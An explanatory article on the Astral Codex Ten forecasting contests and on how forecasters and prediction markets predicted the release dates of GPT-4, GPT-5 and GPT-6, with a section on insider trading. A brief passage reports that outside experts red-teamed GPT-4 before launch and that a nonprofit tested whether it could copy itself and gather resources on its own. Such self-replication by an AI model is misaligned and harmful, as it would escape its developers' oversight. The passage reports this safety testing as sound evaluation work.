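# The GPT-4 release question in the Astral Codex Ten prediction contests

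## Did the 2022 contest ask whether GPT-4 would be released?

Readers of Astral Codex Ten (ACX), a blog by the American psychiatrist Scott Alexander, compete each year to forecast the events of the year ahead. The question list that Alexander published for the 2022 contest has no question about GPT-4. The next contest, which he opened in December 2022, included the question "In 2023 will OpenAI release GPT-4?", which resolved YES.

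GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text how to continue text a user gives it. OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, released its predecessor, GPT-3, in June 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, according to the background note in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model*. If the 2022 contest had included a question on whether GPT-4 would be released that year, the answer would have been NO.

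### From Alexander's predictions to a contest

Alexander's yearly predictions predate the contest. He began publishing them on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, according to *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest* (2024) by Metaculus, a website that collects and combines its users' forecasts. His list for 2022, Astral Codex Ten's *Predictions For 2022*, opened with 92 numbered forecasts of his own, followed by 22 from Future Perfect (a section of the news site Vox) and 30 from the political writer Matt Yglesias. For nearly all of the forecasts by others, he said whether he would hold the original probability, "buy" (raise it) or "sell" (lower it).

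Alexander allowed himself at most five minutes of research on any question. He also avoided prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. He still learned of some betting odds through Vox, which gave the film *Belfast* a 55% chance of winning Best Picture but mentioned that betting markets put it at 30%. Alexander lowered the forecast to 30%.

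Sam Marks, a mathematics graduate student at Harvard, and Eric Neyman, a graduate student at Columbia who worked on ways of combining forecasts, turned the list into a contest. Entrants gave a probability for each of a set of yes-or-no questions. Marks's description set a deadline of 14 February 2022 and held entrants to the limits Alexander had followed, which were to spend at most five minutes on each question and to forecast without consulting prediction markets. If an entrant left a question blank, Alexander's probability was used. The form also showed his probability beside each event, along with the Vox or Yglesias figure where there was one, and Marks told entrants they were free to use these numbers. The entries were therefore far from independent, and their average partly repeats Alexander's own guesses.

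The organisers dropped the personal forecasts, such as whether Alexander would have a child or how many patients his practice would have, and the items he had redacted. Eight lines on the public list show a probability with the event blacked out, all under the headings for his community, his private life and his work. One of them could have concerned an AI company, though the headings make that unlikely, and no entrant could have forecast it anyway.

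### What the list covered on technology

Alexander's own section on economics and technology has eleven items, most of them about prices (Bitcoin, Ethereum, the Dow, GameStop shares, inflation). Only two concern what a technology company would do. They are whether Google would widely allow remote work, at 50%, and whether Starship, the large rocket SpaceX was developing, would reach orbit, at 90%. Starship did not reach orbit in 2022.

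Only one question on the list is about artificial intelligence, and it comes from the part taken from Vox. Future Perfect gave an 85% chance that AI would discover a new drug promising enough for clinical trials, and Alexander gave the same probability. The organisers resolved the question YES, meaning they officially decided that this had happened under the question's written criteria. A forecast about drug discovery gives no information about when a particular company would release its next language model.

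The anonymised scoring data that the organisers released after the contest list 70 events: 34 from Alexander's own forecasts, 18 from Vox and 18 from Yglesias. None of them mentions GPT-4, OpenAI or any language model. This rules out a scored question about GPT-4's release, even one that never appeared on the blog.

That figure of 70 differs from the other published counts. Marks announced 74 events. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022?* (2023), the post with the results, reports 71 questions, of which 61 had a market price to compare with. In the released data, three of the 70 lines have no scores: whether the Biden administration would set a high social cost of carbon, whether Nancy Pelosi would announce her retirement, and a second copy of the question on Emmanuel Macron's re-election. That leaves 67 that counted. The differences are small and do not affect the GPT-4 matter, but anyone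 who recomputes the scores will encounter them.

### The log score

Marks and Neyman graded the entries with the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

If a forecaster puts 90% on YES and the answer is YES, the penalty is −ln 0.90, or 0.105. If the answer is NO, which the forecaster gave only a 10% chance, the penalty is −ln 0.10, or 2.303. Raising the forecast to 99% would reduce the penalty for a correct forecast by only 0.095, to 0.010, but would double the penalty for a wrong one, to 4.605.

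The rule rewards honesty on average. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability q, and who writes down p, expects a penalty of

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is smallest when p equals q. Someone who truly believes 90% and writes 90% expects to lose 0.325. The same person writing 99% expects to lose 0.470.

Under this rule, Alexander lost 2.303 points for his 90% on Starship but only 0.163 for his 85% on the AI-discovered drug. The market price that the organisers used for Starship was about 94%, which did worse than Alexander's forecast, losing 2.81 points. Starship was the average entrant's second-worst question, after whether the Democrats would lose both houses of Congress.

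Marks wanted a score of this kind because calibration alone is a weak test. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the things they rate at 70% come true. In Marks's example, a person who picks a team at random before every basketball game and gives it a 50% chance will end the season almost perfectly calibrated without having given anyone useful information. The log score penalises this caution by ln 2, or 0.693, for every 50% forecast, whatever the result.

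According to Astral Codex Ten, an entrant who guessed 50% throughout would have scored 40.21 on the questions with market prices. The same arithmetic, dividing by 0.693, gives 58 questions rather than 61. The difference of three matches the three lines without scores, so the 61 probably included questions the organisers later set aside.

### Who did well in 2022

The contest drew 508 entrants. Alexander finished at the 54th percentile. He pointed out that he was at a disadvantage because he entered first and everyone else could see his answers. Prediction markets finished at the 99.5th percentile, ahead of 506 entrants.

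A plain average of everyone's forecasts reached the 84th percentile. The average of twelve "superforecasters", whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues had identified as unusually good at forecasting, reached the 97th. An entrant who answered 50% to every question would have placed at about the 11th.

It is less clear how much credit the markets deserve. Alexander called the comparison unfair because traders could research as long as they liked, while entrants had five minutes. Marks and Neyman objected that the markets were also at a disadvantage, because most of the prices came from very small markets, often with fewer than ten traders, on Manifold, a play-money site only a few months old. They thought the markets won because only people who knew something about a question bothered to bet on it, whereas the contest encouraged everyone to answer everything. Both explanations fit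 the result, and one year of data isn't enough to distinguish between them.

Contest entries are also an imperfect record of what people believed. The log score rewards honest probabilities on average, but a prize for first place gives entrants a reason to depart from them. Ryan Kupyn, who won with a score of 25.68, said he had shaped his answers to maximise his chance of winning. He looked for outcomes that other people underrated and tied several forecasts to a Russian invasion of Ukraine. Zach Stein-Perlman, who came eighth, stated in his pseudonym that he was being deliberately overconfident for the same reason.

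No entrant, including Alexander, gave a probability for GPT-4's release in the 2022 contest, so these rankings don't measure how well anyone forecast it. The markets' strong results came from questions about elections, prices and COVID.

### The 2023 contest and its GPT-4 question

The 2023 contest opened before the 2022 results were out, which may be how the two years became confused. SSC Podcast (2022), an audio edition of the blog, carried the announcement of the 2023 contest on 20 December 2022. Two days later, Metaculus' *Announcing the ACX 2023 Prediction Contest!* (2022) confirmed that all fifty questions were available both on Alexander's form and on Metaculus. SSC Podcast (2023) carried the 2022 results on 26 January 2023.

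This time Alexander wrote the rules himself and meant the fifty questions as a common benchmark for people and forecasting sites. Astral Codex Ten's *2023 Prediction Contest* had two tracks. In Blind Mode, open until 10 January 2023, entrants could not look at markets or at each other's answers and could research each question for at most five minutes. In Full Mode, open until 1 February, they could use any source for as long as they wished. Alexander offered at least four prizes of $500, one of them for an entrant picked at random.

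Several changes addressed weaknesses of the previous year's contest. Skipped questions now earned an average score instead of defaulting to Alexander's forecast. Metaculus hid its users' forecasts until 10 January so that Blind Mode entrants could not copy them, according to Metaculus' *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022). Full Mode let individuals do research, as market traders always could. When Blind Mode closed with 3,295 entries, Alexander released anonymised versions of them and, in Astral Codex Ten's *Stage 2 Of Prediction Contest*, invited Full Mode entrants to average them or run any algorithm on them.

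Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) reported that about 460 people took up the invitation. Neyman scored both tracks with Metaculus's scoring function, so the totals are not comparable with those of 2022, though the percentiles roughly are. The markets' lead did not last. Manifold came in at the 89th percentile, one point above Alexander, while Metaculus reached the 99.5th.

This set included the GPT-4 question. Metaculus words it as *In 2023 will OpenAI release GPT-4?* and lists it as resolved YES. Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader, reviewed the contest's questions one by one in *2023 Prediction Evaluations*. One of them was about an OpenAI release, and he made a small play-money profit by betting on YES.

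The criteria were fairly lenient. OpenAI had to publish a paper or web page that at least implicitly declared GPT-4 released or complete, and show some examples of what it could do. It also had to let some outside parties use the model in some form within a reasonable time, but these could be researchers or corporate partners rather than the general public. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's later question on GPT-5 was stricter, since it required that anyone be able to use the model, free or by subscription. A forecaster could reasonably have given the two kinds of release quite different probabilities, even for the same model and year.

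Any product called GPT-4 would count, and so would a model under another name if it improved on GPT-3 about as much as GPT-3 had improved on GPT-2, provided OpenAI did not brand it as a version of GPT-3. "Clear successor" and "reasonable" time both left room for argument, and Alexander had the final say on every resolution. Similar disputes had arisen in the 2022 contest. Pelosi announced that she would step down as Democratic leader but not that she would leave Congress, and Yglesias scored his forecast of her retirement as correct although the event, as written, had not happened. Such disputes changed who held third, fourth and fifth place, and Alexander ended up giving prizes to seven people.

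Alexander also promised to remove any question whose event happened before a track closed, so that early entrants would not be at a disadvantage. A GPT-4 launch in the first days of January would have removed the question from Blind Mode, and a launch later that month would have removed it from Full Mode. Because of this rule, a Full Mode entrant was, for scoring purposes, estimating the chance of a release between 1 February and the end of the year, given that none had happened before. OpenAI launched the model under the name GPT-4 in March, after both tracks had closed, so the question stayed in the contest.

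## What did forecasters expect, and when did GPT-4 arrive?

In 2021, Metaculus users expected OpenAI to announce GPT-4 around August 2022. OpenAI announced it nearly seven months later, on 14 March 2023. It had finished training the model in August 2022, but few people outside the company knew.

### Early forecasts of a 2022 launch

The clearest early forecast comes from a Metaculus question, *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?* (Barnett, 2021), which 37 users answered between 18 June and 1 September 2021. Their community prediction, the site's combined forecast, was 21 August 2022. This date is a median, so the group thought an announcement was about as likely before it as after it. They therefore put the chance of an announcement by the end of 2022 above 50%. How far above depends on the spread of their forecasts, which can't be worked out from the median alone.

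The median forecast was 205 days early. It put GPT-4 354 days after the question closed, and the actual wait was 559 days. However, few users made forecasts, and the question asked about an announcement rather than a release and assumed that OpenAI would create GPT-4. Metaculus eventually resolved the question as Ambiguous, so the error did not affect anyone's score.

Alexander is not known to have published a probability for a release in 2022. When that year's contest closed in February 2022, OpenAI had probably not begun to train GPT-4. OpenAI said in its March 2023 launch announcement that it had trained GPT-3.5 about a year earlier as a first test run of a rebuilt training system, and had then fixed some bugs. It trained GPT-4 next. *GPT 4*, an unofficial reference page on the site LifeArchitect, puts the start of that training in May 2022, which fits this order. To release the model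 in 2022, OpenAI would have had to train, test and launch it within about ten months of the contest deadline.

### Training and testing

OpenAI completed the first of these steps with time to spare. Training ended in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks and the company's attempts to reduce them.

By then OpenAI already had a good idea of how well the model would perform. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains how its engineers trained much smaller models by the same method, using at most one ten-thousandth of the computation, and fitted a curve to the results:

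L(C) = aC^b + c.

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and C is the amount of computation used to train it. The loss falls as C grows, but never below c. The engineers estimated a, b and c from the small models. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, they extended the curve to the full amount of computation and accurately predicted the final loss.

Before training was complete, they also registered predictions of how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from a standard test. These were mostly accurate too, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems. The release date depended on testing and on a business decision by OpenAI, and curves fitted to smaller models could not predict either.

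In the same month that training ended, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm. More than 50 took part, from fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education. They worked with early versions of GPT-4, some with few safeguards and others with protections still in development. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a preliminary test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not yet do so.

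OpenAI changed the model based on the experts' findings. For example, it collected extra data to teach GPT-4 to refuse requests for help making dangerous chemicals. By the company's own measurements, the finished version was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content.

OpenAI has given two lengths for this period. The launch announcement says it spent six months aligning the model, meaning training it to behave as its makers intend. The GPT-4 paper, in a passage quoted on LifeArchitect's page, says it spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before launch. The two figures may cover different work. Between 195 and 225 days passed from the end of training to the launch, depending on the day in August when training ended. This is roughly six and a half to seven and a half months, so OpenAI must have counted both August and March as whole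 months to reach eight.

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had finished training at least three months earlier, but the public saw none of that work in 2022. OpenAI also used lessons and data from ChatGPT in its work on GPT-4.

### Expectations at the turn of the year

In *Top 7 AI Predictions for 2023*, published on 20 December 2022 just as the 2023 contest was opening, Romero (2022) expected GPT-4 in 2023, as rumours suggested, but warned that it might take longer than people thought because of ChatGPT's success. Romero suggested that OpenAI might have moved computing resources from GPT-4 to ChatGPT to meet the unexpected demand, or that it might have already finished training GPT-4 and be holding it back for a few months until the excitement over ChatGPT passed.

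The second guess was right about the state of the model, but whether Romero was right about the motive is harder to judge. According to OpenAI's documents, the company spent the months before launch on testing and alignment, but it may also have had commercial reasons for waiting. Romero gave only the year, without a probability.

Traders on Manifold were more optimistic about an early release. A Manifold employee recalled in *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?* that people were "bullish on a quick release" in late 2022 and that this optimism began to fade at the start of the new year. Part of that decline is to be expected even if traders learn nothing new, because a share that pays out only if GPT-4 launches by a fixed date should lose value with every day that passes without a launch. The fall in prices therefore does not by itself show that the earlier optimism was mistaken.

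Blind Mode entrants answered the contest's GPT-4 question during these same weeks, up to 10 January, and could choose any percentage from 1 to 99. The best evidence of what they thought is indirect. After the year ended, Astral Codex Ten listed the results that had surprised people most: Bitcoin finishing above $30,000, Starship failing to reach orbit, the speed at which inflation fell, and Joe Biden's low approval rating. GPT-4's release was not among them, so most entrants probably thought it likely, but it could have stayed off that list whether their average forecast was 65% or 95%.

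Alexander also entered Blind Mode and came 400th. That rank is based on all his answers, so it doesn't show what probability he gave for GPT-4. The 99.9% that Metaculus displays beside the question, which had 151 forecasters, is the closing community prediction. The answer was public by then, so the figure is little evidence of what forecasters expected beforehand.

### Bing's chatbot and Mowshowitz's bet

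In February 2023, after Full Mode had also closed, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. Manifold's launch-date markets spiked because people suspected the chatbot was GPT-4 under another name.

They were right, but OpenAI kept the secret well. According to the Manifold employee, a separate Manifold market on whether Bing's chatbot ran on GPT-4 hovered between 50% and 60%. Those probabilities give the correct answer a log score penalty between 0.51 and 0.69, which is little or no better than tossing a coin. Anyone could try the chatbot, but hundreds of traders still could not tell from its answers which model they were using. Some confusion lasted until at least May, when *INFER forecasters* (Frick, 2023), an article for the forecasting site INFER, summarized Microsoft's February news as a plan to power its search engine with ChatGPT.

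In mid-February, Mowshowitz spent M500 of Manifold's play money on YES in the contest's GPT-4 question, which pushed the price up to 91%. The question had a much easier deadline than most of the launch-date markets, since it allowed any day up to the end of 2023. He saw no reason for OpenAI to go back on its word. He thought neither OpenAI nor Microsoft cared enough about safety to hold the model back, and that the trouble over Bing's chatbot would not stop them.

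He made a net profit of M58. If all of it came from that one purchase, he had bought about 558 shares, each of which paid M1, at an average price of about 0.90. The market would then have stood a little below 90% before he arrived. This was a good forecast, and one of the few made before GPT-4's release for which we can recover an approximate probability.

A year later, Mowshowitz called the bet a "screaming buy" and said the price should have been above 95%. He had the benefit of hindsight, and a single YES cannot show whether 90% or 95% was the better forecast. His view has some support, however. OpenAI could have delayed the launch by another six months, to September 2023, and the question would still have resolved YES.

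The February market price of 91% may also have understated how confident many traders were. Someone who bought YES at that price could earn at most about 10%, and might have to wait until December to collect it. Mowshowitz noticed this in several of that year's markets, where prices stayed a few points away from certainty because nobody wanted to tie up money for so small a return.

### The launch in March

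The release was harder to predict in markets with short deadlines. In February, Manifold traders were very unsure whether GPT-4 would be out before March, and it was not. On 9 March, Andreas Braun, the chief technology officer of Microsoft Germany, mentioned at an AI event that the release was imminent, and the price jumped. The jump must have been in a market with a later deadline, since one on a launch before March would have closed by then.

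The traders deserve some credit for reacting quickly but not much for foresight, because Braun, an executive at OpenAI's main partner, had all but told them the answer on 9 March, five days before the release. OpenAI was still working on the model then, and its staff ran adversarial tests on the launch version the next day.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and *Fortune* covered it the same day in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023). Paying ChatGPT subscribers could use the model immediately, up to a usage cap. Developers had to join a waiting list, and OpenAI began inviting some of them that day. GPT-4 could also take images as input, but OpenAI was still testing this with a single partner and did not offer it to the public. Even so, the launch went further than the contest question required.

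### Why a 2022 question would have resolved NO

GPT-4 launched 73 days after the end of 2022. For most purposes that settles the matter, but the model had existed for at least four months of that year, which raises the question of which condition it would have failed.

If Alexander had used the wording of the 2023 question a year earlier, the experts whom OpenAI began recruiting in August 2022 might well have satisfied its condition on outside access. OpenAI had also finished training the model. But it had not published a paper or web page presenting GPT-4 as released or complete, or any examples of its output, and the question would have resolved NO for that reason alone.

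The same condition kept the real question open in February 2023. Members of the public used GPT-4 through Bing for weeks, but neither they nor Alexander could cite a statement from OpenAI that the model was GPT-4.

A question on whether OpenAI would finish training GPT-4 by the end of 2022 would have had the opposite answer, but it would have been nearly impossible to resolve on time. Training ended in August 2022, but OpenAI didn't disclose this until it published its launch documents. A judge deciding in the first days of January 2023 would have had only rumours to go on and might reasonably have ruled NO. Metaculus users had picked 21 August 2022, which would have been off by a few weeks at most if they had been forecasting the end of training.

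## What does the case show about forecasting release dates?

GPT-4 came out 73 days after the end of 2022, so the question resolved NO. Because the question could only resolve YES or NO, a forecaster who expected the release in December 2022 would have done no better than one who misjudged the date by years.

### How a deadline magnifies a small error

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a forecaster gives a new model a monthly release rate of 10%. This means that each month has a 10% chance of bringing the release, if the company has not released the model before. The chance that twelve months pass without a release is 0.9^12, or about 28%, so the chance of a release within the year is

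1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 72%.

A 72% forecast that the company will release the model during the year has a log score penalty of 0.33 if it does and 1.26 if it doesn't. The higher penalty applies equally whether the company releases the model ten weeks after the year ends or abandons the project. A deadline ten weeks later would have raised the forecast only to 78%, but it would have changed the answer from no to yes.

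GPT-5 is a real example of a near miss. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, a week after the deadline in Manifold's *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* (2025), which resolved NO. Traders had put the chance at 19% in mid-July, which gives a mild penalty of 0.21. A forecast of 80% would have received a penalty of 1.61 for an error that may have been only a few days.

After a question resolves NO, a forecaster who still believes in a rate of 10% a month should give 72% again for the next year. Under a constant rate, a release doesn't become more likely because it seems overdue. A forecaster who was unsure of the rate should go lower. If rates of 5% and 20% a month seemed equally likely at the start, the forecast for the first year would be 70%. A year without a release is much more likely under the slower rate, so the forecast for the second year falls to 51%.

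A forecast above 72% requires news that the rate has risen, such as a report that the company has finished training the model or has begun giving it to outside testers. A rate of 20% a month would give 93% for a full year. The price of 91% after Mowshowitz's bet in February 2023, with ten and a half months left, implies about the same rate. Leaks can raise the estimate much faster. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) reports that in April 2026, the price on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, for an announcement of GPT-5.5 by 23 April rose from 64% to 93% within a week, after a leak from OpenAI's coding tool Codex.

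### What a single NO says about a forecaster

The Metaculus users who in 2021 thought a 2022 announcement more likely than not were wrong about GPT-4, but one launch can't show whether their probabilities were unreasonable. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 72% will still see a NO 28% of the time. Suppose a critic thinks the right figure was 50%, and an onlooker finds the two figures equally believable before the result. A NO is about 1.8 times as likely under the critic's figure, so it should raise the onlooker's probability that the critic is right only from 50% to 64%.

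Even dozens of questions can leave doubt about a forecaster's skill. In *2024 ACX Predictions*, Mowshowitz reported that he had won 30 of his 2023 markets and lost 12, a success rate of 71%. He had paid an average price of about 58%. If the prices had been correct and the results independent, he would have expected about 24 wins and had roughly a 5% chance of winning 30 or more. He also suspected that he had benefited from a year in which not much happened outside AI. If so, many of his bets paid off for the same reason, and the 42 results are weaker evidence than 42 independent results would be.

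If a forecaster kept saying 72% and the events happened 60% of the time, it would take about 55 independent questions to clearly distinguish the gap from chance. Release dates give forecasters far fewer chances to learn. OpenAI launched only three whole-numbered generations of GPT between 2023 and September 2026.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the closest study of forecasting accuracy, compared survey forecasts for 2025 with the results. The median forecasts were mostly accurate on five benchmarks related to AI research and development. Release dates depend on company decisions as well as on what models can do, so this accuracy may not carry over to them.

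### Do forecasters expect releases too early?

The record for GPT-4 and GPT-5 suggests that they do. In September 2024, traders on Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model* gave GPT-5 a 23% chance of release before January 2025, 43% before February and 62% before March. These prices imply that, if GPT-5 was not already out, it had an 8% chance of release in December, 26% in January and 33% in February. OpenAI missed all six of the market's deadlines, the last by more than five months. The six NOs all come from one late launch, so they are weaker evidence than six independent misses would be.

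Metaculus users came closer with GPT-5. The question *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023) opened the day after GPT-4's launch. It asked for a date, so forecasters could spread probability across many dates and get some credit for a near miss. By March 2025, the median from 996 forecasters was 5 July 2025, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from 1 May to 30 September. GPT-5 arrived 33 days after the median, well inside that range.

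The final Metaculus median was 14 August, a week too late. A quarter of the final forecast's probability was still on dates before 30 July, which had already passed, so many users had evidently stopped updating. A separate question, Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024), ended with a median of 12 August. Metaculus gave the community "baseline" scores of 7.0 for the announcement and 11.6 for public availability. Forecasters would score roughly zero by spreading their probability evenly over the allowed dates, so over the life of the two questions they did only a little better than that.

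Then GPT-6 came much sooner than the few people forecasting it on Metaculus had expected. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. This was earlier than the middle half of the forecasts in two readings from the second half of 2025. The reading shown beside H559's question in November 2025 had a median of 6 May 2027 from 15 forecasters, and its middle half started on 11 November 2026. The other, shown with Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025), had a median of 9 March 2027 and a middle half starting on 26 September 2026.

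| Model | Date of forecast | Median forecast | Actual date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June–September 2021 | 21 August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 205 days too early |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | Mid-February 2025 | 7 August 2025 | About six months too early |
| GPT-5 | By March 2025 | 5 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 33 days too early |
| GPT-5 | At the close | 14 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 7 days too late |
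| GPT-6 | November 2025 | 6 May 2027 | 3 September 2026 | 245 days too late |

The gaps between generations may explain the last error. GPT-4 came out about 33 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 about 29 months after GPT-4. In November 2025, forecasters expected OpenAI to speed up and release GPT-6 21 months after GPT-5, but it took only 13 months.

Not all forecasts about GPT-5 were too early, either. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd gave a final probability of 2.27% to a public release in 2023, and lost only 0.02 when the question resolved NO. Three launches are too few to establish that forecasters err mostly by predicting releases too early, especially since overlapping groups made several of the forecasts about the same model.

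Prediction markets did reasonably well on GPT-6 in the final weeks before its release. 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report drawing on Yahoo Finance, gave Polymarket's prices on 19 August as 59% for a release by 15 September and 72% for one by the end of September. On Myriad, another prediction market, traders put 39% on the week from 31 August to 6 September, when GPT-6 was released.

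Some of these prices deserve little weight, however. In mid-August, Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 15, 2026?*, a page tracking a Polymarket contract, showed 21%. Traders had exchanged only about $11 in that market over the previous day, so a single small bet could have moved the price. Either the price nearly tripled to 59% within days or the news report described a different contract. If GPT-6 is released by the deadline, the log score penalty would be 1.56 for a 21% forecast and 0.53 for a 59% forecast.

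### Created, announced or released

The verb in a forecasting question can change the answer as much as the date can. OpenAI created GPT-4 in 2022, and the public got access to it through Microsoft's Bing chatbot before OpenAI announced it in 2023.

Two contracts on GPT-5 show how much room for disagreement detailed market rules can leave. Manifold's *Is there a Kalshi/Polymarket arbitrage regarding the GPT-5 release?* compared the contracts, which were on two real-money prediction markets. In the title of Kalshi's contract, the question was whether OpenAI would have GPT-5 "revealed" in 2024. In the summary, it was whether GPT-5 had been "created" before 2025, but the payout rule required OpenAI to have announced its creation. If OpenAI had finished the model in 2024 and kept it secret until 2025, as it had done with GPT-4 two years earlier, the answer would have been YES under the summary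 and NO under the payout rule.

Polymarket's contract paid out if OpenAI did not announce the completion of GPT-5 in 2024. Only official communications counted, so an interview with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would not have been enough.

YES on one contract corresponded to NO on the other, so a trader could cover both outcomes by buying YES on both. If the criteria had matched, exactly one share would have paid $1, and buying both for less than $1 would have guaranteed a profit. But Kalshi required a model named GPT-5, whereas Polymarket also accepted a successor to GPT-4 under another name. If OpenAI had announced a successor under another name, neither share would have paid. For the same reason, a forecaster comparing the two prices would have been comparing the probabilities of slightly different events.

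Other sites required public access. Manifold's September 2024 market required a broad release, free or at a reasonable price, and excluded a preview through Microsoft's cloud service. The RAND Forecasting Initiative was more lenient and clarified that a release by Microsoft would count. Under that rule, the Bing chatbot could have produced a YES for GPT-4 in February 2023, provided the judges could tell which model it used. Manifold's question about July 2025 had "before July 31" in its title but "on or before July 31" in its criteria, so a launch on July 31 would have caused a dispute.

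These distinctions made no difference for GPT-5 on Metaculus, where the questions about announcement and public availability resolved to the same hour, but they did matter for GPT-6. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) described the events of 3 September as a release. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world's most intelligent and aligned model'* (Schoon, 2026) noted the same day that readers couldn't use the model yet. OpenAI planned to bring it to paying ChatGPT users and developers over the following week, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026). *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reported that by the next day it was reaching business customers and subscribers on plans costing $100 or $200 a month.

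A question with a 3 September deadline could therefore have resolved YES for "announced" and NO for "available to the public". The Polymarket contract quoted in Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by December 31, 2026?* required public access. An open beta or open waiting list would count, but a closed beta would not. With a deadline at the end of the year, a few days' difference between announcement and access did not affect the resolution.

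### The developer chooses the date

OpenAI can also move a launch earlier or later after forecasters have made their predictions, and it has done both. It brought GPT-5.2 forward from late to early December 2025 because of competition from Google's Gemini 3, according to the background note in Manifold's *Will OpenAI announce a new GPT-5-level model before 1 July 2026?*. According to 商傳媒, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it had slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "critical" level of hacking ability. Polymarket's price for a GPT-6 release by the end of September fell only from about 78% in July to 72% after the announcement.

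Employees and partners may hear of such changes before the public does. *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, written by a Manifold employee, describes people at a Manifold party and a regular dinner who claimed to be trading on GPT-4's launch with inside information. One of them had bet everything on a release by a certain date and lost, allegedly because OpenAI delayed its planned launch. The employee suspected that insiders had placed some of the large YES bets in February 2023, but the accounts were anonymous. All of this is hearsay from someone who worked for the site, though the story of the loss is plausible because a company can change its plans after insiders learn of them.

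The employee welcomed these traders because they improve public forecasts. If an insider's purchases raise the price of a coming launch from 60% to 90%, everyone who looks at the market gets a better forecast, and the log score penalty if the market resolves YES falls from 0.51 to 0.11. But insiders profit at the expense of traders who could not have known the date, and they have a reason to hide what they know. The employee noted that someone who knew the date would earn more with a standing offer to buy just above the current price than with a sudden large purchase. Such an offer can hold the price close to its old level while the insider buys, so the public may learn less than the argument for insider trading assumes.

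Traders on Manifold lost only play money, so the harm was small. With real money, the unfairness seems to outweigh the benefit, at least for launch dates, because the public learns only a few days early what the company is about to announce anyway.

Real-money cases have since appeared. In early 2026, OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to a *Wired* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not say what the employee had bet on. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts since March 2023, some of them on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet $309,486 on the correct outcome. The pattern is suspicious, but it doesn't prove who held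 the accounts or what the holders knew.

The best-documented prosecution concerns search data rather than a model release. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using confidential company information to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). These are allegations, and the engineer asked the court to dismiss them in September (*Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, Slashdot, 2026). *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), a summary by the law firm Debevoise, describes harm to the company as well as to other traders. Prosecutors allege that early disclosure could have reduced media interest and the value of a coordinated launch. An AI company could make the same complaint about a leaked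 release date.

Polymarket and Kalshi had courted people with inside information as a source of "signal", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Kalshi has since fined a video editor for the YouTuber MrBeast $20,000 and suspended him for two years over bets on his employer's videos, Fortune (2026) reported. Employers are also tightening their rules, as AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) described in November. If such rules work, release markets will become fairer, but their prices in the last days before a launch may become less accurate.
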